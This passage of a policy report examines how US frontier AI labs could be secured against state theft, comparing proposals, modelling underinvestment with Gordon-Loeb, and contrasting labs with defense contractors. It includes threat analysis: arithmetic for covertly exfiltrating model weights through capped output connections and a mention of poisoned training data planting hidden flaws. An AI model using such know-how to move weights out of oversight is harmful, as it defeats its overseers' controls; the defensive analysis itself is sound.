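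Arnold compares the most advanced labs to private nuclear facilities and thinks it is unreasonable to expect companies to defend themselves against a state. He calls the security spending a "strategic co-investment by the government", which implies taxpayers would pay part of the cost, but he gives no figures. He also supports a bill that would have the NSA write a security playbook for advanced AI.

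Others would borrow individual requirements from defense contracting. An article that The Greek Courier (2025) reposted in December recommends requiring companies to report major cyber incidents to federal agencies, similar to the reporting rule in defense contracts. It argues that this would cost little and show officials how serious the problem is. The Splice Today opinion piece *America's AI Boom Comes With a National Security Question* calls for stricter background checks, FBI liaisons inside the major labs and more American-born staff.

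### What the labs have asked for

According to The Greek Courier, OpenAI recommended in March 2025 that the US government introduce security controls covering cybersecurity, model weights and personnel, ideally in coordination with the labs and allied governments. On June 2, 2026, OpenAI set out a fuller position in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a proposal for a federal law.

Under that proposal, companies would have to protect unreleased weights with cybersecurity and insider-threat measures, much as seven of them promised in 2023. They would also have to report unauthorized access to sensitive weights. Large developers would hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Organizations certified by CAISI would periodically conduct technical assessments of those above certain capability thresholds, including the security of their models. Companies that broke the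 rules on transparency, reporting and safety would face penalties, and the federal law would replace state laws on the same risks.

OpenAI does not specify which attackers the defenses must stop. It does not propose security clearances, ownership limits or government inspections of company sites. It also proposes no public money for the labs' own security, so the companies would pay for it, while taxpayers would fund CAISI.

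In a critique for the Institute for Security and Technology that shares its title with OpenAI's proposal, Khan (2026) questions the use of private assessors. She suggests that, with only about five frontier labs, the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps sooner and more independently than firms paid by the labs. OpenAI also differs from the White House over which agency should take charge. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reports that the company prefers CAISI, a civilian body, to oversee frontier AI safety, whereas the president's executive order that week gave the NSA the job of evaluating risks.

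Anthropic has asked for more government involvement in both security and safety. According to the encyclopedia article *AI Action Plan*, stronger security at AI labs was one of its four main requests when the administration invited comments on the plan in early 2025. Khan reports that in June 2026 the company proposed a testing regime modeled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails. OpenAI would let the government test models before release but not block their release. Anthropic's proposal covers model releases and would not by itself require labs to keep spies out.

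Google's comments on the Action Plan focused on energy infrastructure, international rules and research funding, according to the same encyclopedia. Its AI lab, Google DeepMind, had already published a scale of security levels from 0 to 4. Aschenbrenner noted in 2024 that DeepMind then rated itself at level 0.

In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued against closing models to keep them from China. He said that Chinese spies could steal closed models anyway, and that closing them would put the United States and its allies at a disadvantage.

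Since 2026 some proposals have dealt only with distillation. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* calls on the government and the labs to develop defenses together. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank IAPS, recommends that officials consider trade restrictions and sanctions on the companies that do the copying, and explore defensive guidelines led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. These measures would put most of the legal burden on foreign copiers instead of American labs.

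### Open models, concentrated power and accountability

A rule requiring developers to keep frontier weights secret would end their open release, which defenders of open models think would be a serious loss. In the Action Plan, the Trump administration argues that start-ups can use open models without depending on one supplier, that businesses and governments can run them on data too sensitive to send to an outside company, and that academic researchers often need access to weights. The plan leaves the decision to publish with the developer.

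Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe and reject a more sweeping version of this view. Its supporters oppose any requirements on AI developers and say open release poses no real security threat because AI helps defenders more than attackers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Statement on President Trump’s AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* takes a middle position. It recognizes the benefits of openness but calls for an urgent national security discussion of its limits, because Chinese labs and military bodies can use whatever American companies publish.

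Some people who want strict security also fear that it could concentrate power. Harris and Harris warn that a well-guarded superintelligence project would leave a handful of people in control of the technology, because secrecy requires a small group. They say a political appointee with a four-year term could end up more powerful than any leader in history. They would build in checks from the start, including protection for whistleblowers, direct contact between overseers and researchers, and a way to halt development. Arnold has written books about the harms of government secrecy, but concludes that transparency alone cannot protect the labs from spies.

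The AI Now Institute is a research group critical of the technology industry. On December 8, 2026, its senior fellow Aya Ibrahim discussed recent security scares in Marketplace's *AI labs are becoming espionage targets* (2026), including the case of an engineer accused of planting a bug in OpenAI's offices. She argued that AI companies handle technology that is key to defense without the security and oversight expected of defense contractors, and that some of them might not want the same governance. On that view, a lab could welcome the government's protection while resisting its supervision. A colleague at the institute has said that trusting companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. Ibrahim addressed who should answer to the government, but did not list specific duties or propose a way to pay for them.

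### The positions side by side

| Date | Holder | Position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner | Clearances, SCIFs, isolated data centers and NSA testing | Only the government can help keep AGI secrets from China |
| July 2024 | Zuckerberg, Meta | Do not close models to keep them from China | Spies could steal closed models anyway |
| March 2025 | Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | Defend against terrorists and insiders, with state intelligence and vetting help | Stopping superpowers would drive out talent and provoke rivals |
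| April 2025 | Harris and Harris | NSA help now; strict vetting and state-funded security in any national project | China has almost certainly penetrated the labs |
| July 2025 | Trump administration | Cooperation on security without new mandates | Regulation would slow American AI |
| August 2025 | Arnold | Clearances, audits and state secrecy for high-risk models | Companies cannot defend themselves against states |
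| June 2026 | OpenAI | Legal duty to protect unreleased weights, with audits and theft reports | Voluntary promises are not enough |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Government power to block or reverse releases | Models that fail tests should not be in use |
| December 2026 | Ibrahim, AI Now | Labs lack the oversight expected of contractors | Their technology is key to defense |

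## Testing whether AI firms spend too little on security

A company whose most valuable asset is a set of files has good reason to guard them even if no law requires it. So it isn't obvious that AI labs, left to themselves, will spend too little on keeping state attackers out, though nearly every proposal for new security duties assumes this.

The usual argument that AI firms spend too little on security is that theft creates an externality, a cost that falls on others and that the firm therefore doesn't take into account. The Council of Economic Advisers warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that externalities may lead companies to "rational underinvestment" in cybersecurity. "Rational" here means that even a well-run company with accurate information could spend too little.

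### How a careful firm could still underspend

If a state steals a frontier model's weights, the lab still has its own copy and its customers can keep using the product. The lab may lose part of its lead, and some sales if the thief's companies offer a cheap imitation. Other people bear the rest of the harm: targets of cyberattacks the thief runs with the model, allied countries that face weapons it helped design, and potentially everyone if it helps someone make a biological weapon. The lab's shareholders also cannot lose more than the company is worth.

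The harm that stealing an AI model could do to people outside the firm grows as models improve. Jeffrey Ladish thought in early 2024 that existing models were too weak for their theft to be catastrophic, but security that was adequate then may be far too low now.

Competition also discourages spending on security. Ladish guessed, with little confidence in the number, that defending against the most capable states would take about a third of an AI company's budget. A lab that paid this would fall behind rivals that didn't, which he called a tragedy of the commons. He thought commercial incentives might get labs to SL3, and some to SL4, but not to SL5.

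A lab would also struggle to charge for better protection, because customers and investors can't see it. A customer can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes good code, but has no way to tell whether the lab could keep its weights from being stolen in a long operation by Chinese intelligence. The lab may not know either. Auditors can check that known safeguards are in place, but that reveals much less about whether the lab could stop an attacker who uses flaws nobody else has discovered.

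If most thefts by states stay hidden, a lab may not suffer the private losses that should motivate it to spend more on security. An undiscovered theft drives away no customers and does not lower the share price. Managers also learn nothing from it, whereas a company hit by ransomware knows at once that its defenses failed.

Finally, a company can make theft harder but can do little to punish it. Governments can prosecute spies, impose sanctions and retaliate, while an American company that hacks back is likely to break the law. This is a reason for government involvement even if labs spend the right amount on security, since a dollar spent on deterrence may protect the public better than another dollar spent on a lab's defenses.

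### Estimating the gap with the Gordon-Loeb model

Economists have a standard way to work out how much a firm should spend on protecting information. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, start with a firm's vulnerability, v, which is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing beyond its existing defenses. Extra spending, z, lowers that probability, but each dollar achieves less than the one before. In the simplest version of one of their formulas, the remaining probability of a breach is:

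S(z) = v / (az + 1)

Here a measures how much protection money buys. If L is the loss from a successful attack, the firm wants to minimize the sum of its spending and its expected loss, z + S(z)L. It should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, which gives the best amount:

z* = (√(vaL) − 1) / a

If vaL is 1 or less, even the first dollar is not worth spending, and the best amount is zero.

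This example uses hypothetical numbers. In it, a state is certain to attack and has a 30% chance of success, so v = 0.3. Spending is in units of $100 million and a = 0.5, so the first $200 million halves the risk. A theft costs the lab $10 billion and society as a whole, including the lab, $100 billion.

| | Counting only the lab's loss | Counting the whole social loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a theft | $10 billion | $100 billion |
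| Best spending | About $575 million | About $2.25 billion |
| Remaining risk of theft | 7.7% | 2.4% |
| Spending plus society's expected loss | $8.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

If the lab raised its spending from $575 million to $2.25 billion, it would pay about $1.7 billion more and reduce its own expected loss by only about $530 million. Society's expected loss would fall by $5.3 billion. Stopping at $575 million therefore makes financial sense for the lab, but the public would be much better off if it spent more.

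The gap depends heavily on the assumption that society loses ten times as much as the lab. If the social loss were only $20 billion, the best spending would be about $895 million and the remaining risk 5.5%, which might not justify setting up a regulator. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the ratio. Someone who thinks a stolen model could help kill millions will choose a far higher ratio than someone who expects the theft to produce a cheaper rival chatbot.

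How well the spending works matters as much. Suppose defenses against states are so poor that halving the risk takes $10 billion. The lab then does best to spend nothing extra, while society would want it to spend about $7.3 billion to cut the risk from 30% to 17%. If halving the risk cost more than about $30 billion, extra spending would not be worthwhile for society either.

Gordon and Loeb also assume that a firm can buy security in small increments. Defenses against states may instead require large projects, such as an isolated data center, which protects little until it is finished, and a lab may reasonably put off a project that size. The attacker in their model does not respond to better defenses by trying harder or giving up. They wrote that the model is "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets" or catastrophic losses, so applying it to a $100 billion public loss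 goes beyond its purpose. Doing so probably makes the social figure too low, since, as they note, a risk-averse decision maker would spend more.

Two of their results favor the labs. For the two families of formulas they studied, the best level of spending never exceeds about 37% of the loss the firm would expect if it spent nothing extra, and for the formula used here the limit is 25%. A firm that leaves some risk in place is therefore not necessarily negligent. They also found that some information is too exposed to be worth protecting, such as a plan to sell part of a company when too many people already know about it. A training method that hundreds of researchers use every day may be similar, so a lab that guards its weights closely but its know-how loosely could be making a sensible choice.

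### Signs that the market is working

Labs have greatly increased their security work without being legally required to. According to Ladish, Anthropic's security team had two part-time members in 2022. By February 2024 it had a few dozen, and the company planned to double that number soon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, estimates that 5% to 10% of employees would need to do security or related work to protect weights against non-state attackers.

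By November 2026 the labs were also hiring former intelligence staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation that found OpenAI had hired from the CIA and installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former NSA director sits on its board. Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence services for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab.

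These costly measures show that the labs take the threat seriously, but not that they spend enough. The firm in the illustrative example spends more than half a billion dollars on security, which is still far less than would be best for society. As models become more valuable, even a company that ignores everyone else's losses will spend more on security.

Listing shares puts some further pressure on AI firms to spend on security. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, and Constantin reports that the company warned in its filing beforehand that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that foreign states or competitors might pressure staff. Investors can now ask about these risks every quarter. But they have most reason to care about losses to the company, and a warning in a filing may protect it from lawsuits without making its systems safer.

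Large customers are another source of pressure. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, predicts that businesses and governments will tend to be more cautious buyers than consumers, who often lack information about the risks. A bank that uses an AI model wants the lab to protect the bank's data, but it has much less reason to care whether China gets a copy of the weights, because the bank's own service would work just as well afterward. Strong access controls help protect both the data and the weights, while hardware limits on copying weights mainly protect the lab and the public. Models that a lab uses only internally have no outside customers to demand security.

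Insurers could require safeguards as a condition of coverage, as they do for fire. But they need a record of past losses to set premiums, and no theft of frontier weights has been confirmed. Their policies would also normally cover the lab's own losses or claims against it, which leaves out most of the harm to the public. CNAS recommends that the government help AI insurance markets emerge, which suggests that these markets aren't yet strong enough to make labs adopt safeguards.

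Labs could even spend too much on security. If several labs have similar models and a state needs only one, it will probably attack the weakest lab. Part of each lab's spending then just makes spies more likely to target a competitor, which helps the lab but not the public. This objection is weaker when a state has the resources to attack every lab at once, or when one lab has an unreleased model that no other lab can match.

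### How Anthropic changed its promises

A company's published commitments can show what it is willing to give up for security. Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy several times since 2023, and some of the changes loosened its promises to protect against state attackers and insiders.

The policy uses Anthropic's own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which differ from RAND's security levels. Anthropic (2023) promised that if its models reached ASL-3, meaning they could substantially increase the risk of a catastrophe, states could not steal them cheaply. It also promised to pause training if its models' abilities got ahead of its security. It added that dangerous models at other companies would not justify dangerous models of its own.

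The March 2025, May 2025 and July 2026 versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* show how the wording changed.

| Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| States that try to steal an ASL-3 model | September 2023: they "cannot steal them without significant expense" | March 2025: state programs "that specifically target us" are out of scope |
| Insiders, at ASL-3 | March 2025: only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" are out of scope | May 2025: "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" are out of scope |
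| Models that dramatically speed up AI research | May 2025: security against theft by states "is required" | July 2026: security around SL4 is a recommendation for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit" to follow alone |

Competition does not clearly explain the first two changes. Anthropic excluded states that specifically target it, because it expected tests to confirm that an ASL-3 model would not make those states much more dangerous. It narrowed the promise on insiders because it thought biological attacks were more likely to come from users getting around a model's safeguards than from stolen weights.

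Still, the change on insiders was larger than its wording suggests. Anthropic defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The exclusion therefore covers the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic made the change the same month it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The timing raises the suspicion that the company could not have met the earlier standard, but does not prove it.

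The change for models that speed up AI research is much better evidence for the externality argument, because Anthropic blamed a "collective action problem". It reasoned that if one company paused to improve its protections while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose influence. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the February 2026 rewrite, also reports Anthropic's view that some of its old commitments made sense only if other companies matched them.

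Anthropic also added promises that depend on what its rivals do. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risks are contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such a case, it will delay as needed to match their precautions. A company that only wanted to avoid the expense would have little reason to make these promises, although Anthropic decides for itself whether the conditions are met.

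This history is limited evidence. The personal essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, whose author was involved with Anthropic's policy, notes that the company had always been able to revise its commitments and had warned that it might do so if others did not make similar ones. The March 2025 version, for example, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. In 2026 the company wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It changed its promises in anticipation of competitive pressure, and its security staff grew even as some of the promises weakened. One company's policy also cannot show how the rest of the industry behaves.

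### Telling underspending from an unsolved problem

A lab may be vulnerable to theft because it won't pay for defenses that work, or because nobody knows how to build them. A law requiring more security spending would help in the first case but might waste money in the second.

If a lab has not adopted a known safeguard that costs less than the harm it would prevent, that is evidence of underspending. Anthropic's earlier decision to limit outgoing data in its network, instead of in hardware as SL4 requires, is a possible example, though engineering may have delayed the hardware limits more than money did. The flaws at OpenAI that a former researcher described to Gladstone would be a clearer example, but OpenAI has not publicly confirmed his account. Fixing known flaws requires no scientific breakthrough, so leaving them unfixed for months suggests that management had other priorities.

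Anthropic's explanations offer evidence both for and against the claim that it spends too little. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic called the required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", which would make any failure to reach them a matter of money and priorities. When it rewrote the policy in February 2026, the company cited RAND's judgment that SL5 was "currently not possible", according to Blockchain News. That is a good reason not to promise SL5, but a weaker reason not to promise SL4, roughly the level Anthropic now recommends to everyone.

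AI companies hold some of the evidence that could settle whether they spend too little on security, such as which projects their security teams proposed and management rejected, and why. If a lab protected a government customer's system much better than its own most capable model, that would show it knew how to protect the model better. Penetration tests before and after a large increase in spending would show whether the money had improved security much. If testers posing as a state attacker got in as easily as before, the lab would need to improve its methods before increasing its budget further.

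Public evidence suggests that labs are most likely to be underspending between SL3 and SL4, where RAND has described safeguards that they have not all adopted. At SL5, the main obstacle is probably a lack of knowledge.

Companies can also spend too little on security research. A lab that invented a better way to isolate its training computers would pay for all the research, but other labs could copy the idea and the public would get much of the benefit. Ladish drew on RAND's estimate that the research needed for SL5 could take as long as five years, a long time for a company that releases several models a year. Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic plans ambitious research projects on stopping the best-resourced attackers, so private companies do fund some of this work, but it is as hard to judge whether they fund enough of it as it is to judge the rest of their security spending.

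### Choosing a remedy

If labs do spend too little on security, the government has a reason to act, but it still has to decide how. Mitch and colleagues found that regulators in several high-risk industries started out believing that market forces were not enough, then built quite different regimes.

A subsidy would lower the price of security. To make the firm in the illustrative example spend $2.25 billion, the government would have to pay 90% of the bill, or about $2 billion. Some of that money would replace the $575 million the firm would have spent anyway. Officials would also need to check the lab was not claiming ordinary computing costs as security. A subsidy would at least spare careful labs a financial disadvantage, but it would not make up for research time lost to stricter procedures.

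Liability would make a lab pay for the harm a theft does to others, but it works badly when thefts stay hidden. Suppose the firm in the example had to pay for the other $90 billion of damage, but only one theft in five came to light. It would expect a theft to cost it $28 billion instead of $100 billion, so it would spend about $1.1 billion and leave a 4.6% risk. It might also look less hard for intruders, because finding one could ruin it. A lab that could not pay the damages would go bankrupt, and its owners would have no reason to worry about losses beyond what the lab could pay.

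CNAS wants Congress to settle liability for AI misuse and for models that act against their developers' intentions, instead of leaving it to the courts. Theft by a state is a harder case, because the lab is also a victim. A court would have to decide what precautions a reasonable company should have taken against an intelligence service, and no agreed standard exists yet.

Shared research would make each dollar of security spending more effective. In the example, suppose new methods doubled the value of a, so that $100 million would halve the risk. A lab that still ignored the public's losses would then cut its spending to about $450 million, but the risk would fall from 7.7% to 5.5%. Shared research is the most natural response to a problem that nobody knows how to solve, and it requires no control over the labs' staff or owners. Labs may worry that working together would break antitrust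 law, so CNAS recommends guidance on when they can coordinate and share information.

As a large customer, the government could also demand better security, or it could require labs to disclose more about their defenses. Buyers and investors have trouble judging security from outside, and both measures would help with that. But too much detail would help attackers, so a lab might have to give the most useful information only to officials.

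A binding standard deals most directly with competition among labs in the same country, since all of them have to pay. It also works even if no theft is ever discovered. Foreign rivals would still gain an advantage, and officials would have to know roughly how much security is worth buying. In the example, a rule that forced the lab to spend more than about $7.5 billion would leave the public worse off than no rule.

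A defense-style regime goes well beyond a standard of this kind. Outsiders cannot see how well a lab protects itself, and the regime's inspections would address that problem. Its limits on foreign owners and non-citizens are meant to keep out people whom a foreign state might control, so they would need separate evidence that such people pose a serious risk and that less drastic controls would not work. Government vetting of staff could be worthwhile even if labs already spent the right amount on security, because officials have intelligence about foreign spies that no company can buy.

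## Where AI labs differ from defense contractors

Frontier labs differ from defense contractors in who pays them, how they use their secrets, how long those secrets stay valuable, and how freely software and staff come and go. Most of these differences would make a defense-style regime more expensive or require changes to it, but wouldn't make it impossible. Only the strictest measures may be unworkable. Nobody has shown how to serve the general public from a fully sealed data center, and very strict secrecy about training methods could stop researchers from working together.

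### Who pays for security

When a company builds a fighter jet for the Pentagon, the Pentagon specifies the aircraft, sets the security rules and pays for both. Under many defense contracts, the company can include the cost of guards and secure rooms in its price as overhead.

A lab has to recover its security costs from the market. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), an investor report on Anthropic, attributed 80% of the company's revenue to businesses and counted more than 1,000 customers with contracts worth over $1 million a year. Few of these customers have a reason to pay extra to keep the model weights from a foreign state, and they can switch to a rival if prices rise.

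This makes the regime more expensive for a lab than for a contractor, but still workable if the rule applies to every American lab. The government could also share the cost without becoming the main customer. Thiergart suggests offering cheaper power, or exemptions from building regulations, to companies that reach a certain security level.

Some people reject the distinction between AI labs and defense contractors. Arnold argued in War on the Rocks that labs already operate as strategic sites, even though the government treats them as commercial ventures. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) likewise argues that Washington should treat lab security as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. If Washington agreed, it would be harder to justify leaving the companies to pay for all of their security.

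A military customer also tells the contractor which information is secret. In an AI lab, nobody knows in advance which experiment will produce a method worth protecting. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), would leave it to each company to decide which methods to protect. A government regime probably couldn't leave that decision to the companies, so it would need officials who understand the research well enough to decide quickly.

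### Weights that have to answer customers

A defense contractor can lock a weapon design in a vault and show it only to the people building the weapon, but an AI lab earns money from a model only while its weights are running on chips that serve customers. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in chip memory, explains that companies spread this work over rented chips, shared data centers and many regions. This gives a thief many places to look for the weights, and plenty of time to do so because the same weights stay in use for millions of requests.

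In 2025, Nevo told AI Frontiers that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. Cryptographers have decades of evidence that a computer can use a secret key 100 million times without exposing it, but nobody has comparable evidence for model weights. Researchers had already recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries.

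Limits on outgoing data are also weaker on a busy public service. At roughly four bytes per token, a connection capped at one megabyte per second can carry about 250,000 tokens a second, so a service that produces ten million tokens a second would need 40 such connections. An attacker who controlled all 40 and used a tenth of their capacity could hide a terabyte of weights among the customers' answers in about three days. A single connection would take about eleven and a half days, even at full capacity.

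In 2025, Thiergart asked whether a lab at SL5 could serve a model at all. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), her group's draft standard, covers only training and internal use. Labs would keep weights in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Only tested and digitally signed code could run there. Any transfer too large for the capped connection between enclaves would travel on encrypted physical media, which may rule out training one model across several distant sites.

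RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) partly answers Thiergart's question. RAND proposes SL5 data centers that answer queries through one-way data links and strictly separated systems, and judges that companies could build them now with proven technology. But these data centers would have fixed software, few connections and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would be a poor fit for a consumer chatbot that searches the web and changes every few weeks.

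Another approach, confidential computing, protects data even while a chip processes it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends it for model weights, and Anthropic has published design principles for serving customers this way. But the hardware isn't ready for SL5. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a separate processor to isolate their memory, and commercial designs aren't built to resist physical attacks.

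For now, a law that required SL5 for every copy of every model would probably end most public AI services. Requiring SL5 only for models that stay inside the lab, and a lower level for those sold to customers, would be expensive but workable.

### Secrets that last for months

The US Air Force still guards details of the B-2 bomber, which first flew in 1989. AI secrets lose their value much faster. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, if the price of computing power stayed the same, matching a $200 million model would cost $25 million two years later.

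A standard government background check can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers, so a researcher might be cleared to see a method only after competitors had discovered it. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a Cipher Brief opinion piece written after DeepSeek's rise, cites estimates that China was only seven to ten months behind.

But costs fall only for developers who know the better methods, and secrecy can keep those methods from a rival. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some methods give an advantage for only weeks, while others may stay valuable for years and improve several generations of models. Even a short lead could matter greatly. Aschenbrenner argued in Situational Awareness that a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe, but a lead of one or two months would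 leave none.

The short life of AI secrets is a reason to adapt the security regime for defense contractors rather than abandon it. Vetting would have to be faster, and secrecy could expire after a set number of months unless someone showed a reason to extend it.

### Borrowed software and mobile staff

RAND's measures for SL5 include using only software that the lab wrote itself or got from an extremely reliable source. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* guesses that a list of all the software a frontier lab's researchers use would be longer than the essay itself. Much of that software is open source, and Tucker (2026) reports that attackers are targeting open-source AI. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even amateurs could get at a lab's secrets by tampering with software it depends on.

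Defense contractors use open-source software too. Common precautions include auditing outside code, freezing the versions in use and downloading new code into a separate environment. Under the SL5 draft, researchers could still experiment quickly on the wider isolated network, while the machines that hold weights would run only the software they need. These steps would take time and money but would not cut a lab off from open source or published research.

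Training data is harder to protect because labs bring in enormous amounts of text, images and code from outside, any of which an attacker may have altered to plant a hidden flaw in the model. The SL5 draft would have labs hold all of it in a separate area for screening, but Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening doesn't stop sophisticated attackers. Few defense contractors take in so much untrusted material, and the rules they follow offer labs little help with it.

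Researchers who leave one lab for another take their old employer's secrets with them, and California, where most of the leading labs are based, bans most agreements not to work for a competitor. Engineers also move between defense contractors, but they remain bound by the secrecy agreement they signed with the government.

How much this matters depends on how many people must know a secret. Aschenbrenner thought that only dozens of people at a lab needed the key details of a breakthrough, and that a lab could vet and monitor a group that small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are less optimistic, because many methods are useful only if engineers across the company can apply them. Workshop participants told them that some of the most important ideas in AI could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

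At the highest level of protection for methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban remote work and restrict travel, and they also list on-site living quarters. Nobody could work on more than one of the most sensitive projects, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several. The experts they consulted largely agreed that such measures would be costly and necessary against the strongest attackers, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth the disruption.

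Applying those rules to a whole lab is the least workable option. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers ordered to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. A rule covering all frontier labs would leave them fewer places to go, but they could still move to a smaller company or abroad. Restricting a few small teams is more realistic, if those teams can keep their methods to themselves.

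### Companies that already do both kinds of work

Some companies serve the public and handle military secrets by keeping the two kinds of work separate. Amazon Web Services rents computing power to almost anyone, and since 2017 it has also run a separate Secret Region, cut off from the public internet, for US government work. The Defense Department's standard for cloud companies that handle Secret information is Impact Level 6 (IL6). The *SL5 Control Catalog*, an online list of proposed safeguards for frontier AI, starts from IL6 but changes some controls and adds others.

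SpaceX sells Starlink internet service to households and a separate service, Starshield, to governments, with extra encryption for classified equipment. But it can't completely separate its commercial and government work, because US export controls cover its rocket technology even when the customer is a private satellite company. Export controls on model weights would similarly apply to a lab's commercial business.

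On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced deals with seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to work on classified networks, and added Oracle later that day (Breaking Defense, 2026). The deals cover IL6 and the more restricted IL7 networks. Officials didn't say when the work would start, what it was worth or which models would run first (WinBuzzer, *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks*, 2026). Anthropic was absent because of a dispute over limits on military use (Martin, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, 2026).

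These arrangements show that a commercial lab can supply a classified customer without turning its whole business into a defense contractor. They do much less to protect the lab's own secrets, because a classified contract's security requirements cover only the copy of the model on the classified network.

The boundary between AI labs and their government partners can also be a weakness. Los Alamos National Laboratory runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* notes that the national laboratories keep classified weapons systems on isolated networks, while the research systems around them are more open. As the hardened systems become harder to attack, spies have more reason to target a partner with weaker defenses.

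### What a cleared unit inside a lab would protect

Suppose a state has a 20% chance of stealing a model from a lab's public data centers and a 2% chance of stealing it from the lab's cleared unit. If the two attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 21.6%. Securing the cleared unit perfectly would lower that only to 20%.

The labs are also known to be weak on the public side. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes a December 4 Financial Times report that placed both companies at or just below SL3. A cleared unit would therefore do almost nothing to protect the weights of a model already on sale, but it could protect other things.

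| Asset | Would a cleared unit protect it? |
|---|---|
| Weights of a model on public sale | Hardly, because a thief can go after the public copies |
| Weights of an unreleased model | Yes, until the lab releases it |
| Training methods | Only if the people who know them work inside the unit |
| A version trained on classified data | Yes, if no copy leaves |
| The government's questions and documents | Yes |

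The case for a split company is strongest for unreleased models. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a lab close to fully automating AI research, whose best models would be worth more used in internal research than sold to customers. Such a lab could keep its strongest model in the sealed unit and sell a weaker one. Releasing a model would then resemble declassifying a document, since the lab would knowingly accept a higher risk of theft.

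The benefit shrinks if competition pushes a lab to release each model within weeks of finishing it. The released model may also share much of its design with the one the lab keeps internal, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

A lab could set up such a unit without a classified contract. The SL5 draft copies the construction rules for SCIFs but lets the company's own chief security officer approve the site. It replaces government clearances with five private levels of vetting. Only people at the top level could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and they would have to go in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can stop a determined state, or whether companies will need government help or new legal powers.

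### Thefts from defense contractors

Contractors' experience should also lower expectations of the regime. *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* cites research that Chinese hackers targeted more than 100 American drone companies, including major defense contractors, between 2011 and 2013, and stole designs. The figure includes every company targeted, whether or not the hackers succeeded, and the research as cited doesn't separate classified designs from less protected ones. Even so, the thefts show that doing defense work under its security rules doesn't make a company safe from a state.

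The rules do achieve something. The F-35 hackers started with less secure suppliers, which suggests that stronger defenses made some targets less attractive. For AI labs, the equivalent weak points include cloud companies, outside contractors and software suppliers. Rules that covered only the labs themselves would leave a state attacker several other ways in.

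## Estimating the cost in money and research speed

A defense-style regime would cost an AI lab money and slow its research, and it could make safety research especially difficult. The lab might also lose staff, above all foreign researchers who could not pass the vetting. Some of the security measures have published cost estimates, but the evidence on lost research speed is almost all expert opinion.

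### What the Pentagon expects contractors to pay

The Defense Department's final rule on CMMC, its cybersecurity certification program, includes these cost estimates for a small firm (Federal Register, 2024).

| CMMC level | Who checks | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | The firm itself | $5,977 a year |
| Level 2, self-assessed | The firm itself | $37,196 over three years |
| Level 2, certified | An accredited outside assessor | $104,670 over three years |
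| Level 3 | Government assessors | $2.7 million once, $490,000 a year, and $12,802 for assessment over three years |

Level 3 comes closest to what the labs need. The department explained in its draft rule (Federal Register, 2023) that this level adds protection against attackers with great expertise and resources, who may combine hacking with physical intrusion and deception. The total cost is about $4.3 million over three years, including the Level 2 certificate a firm needs to qualify. Less than 3% of that goes on assessments, and nearly all of it goes on the protections themselves.

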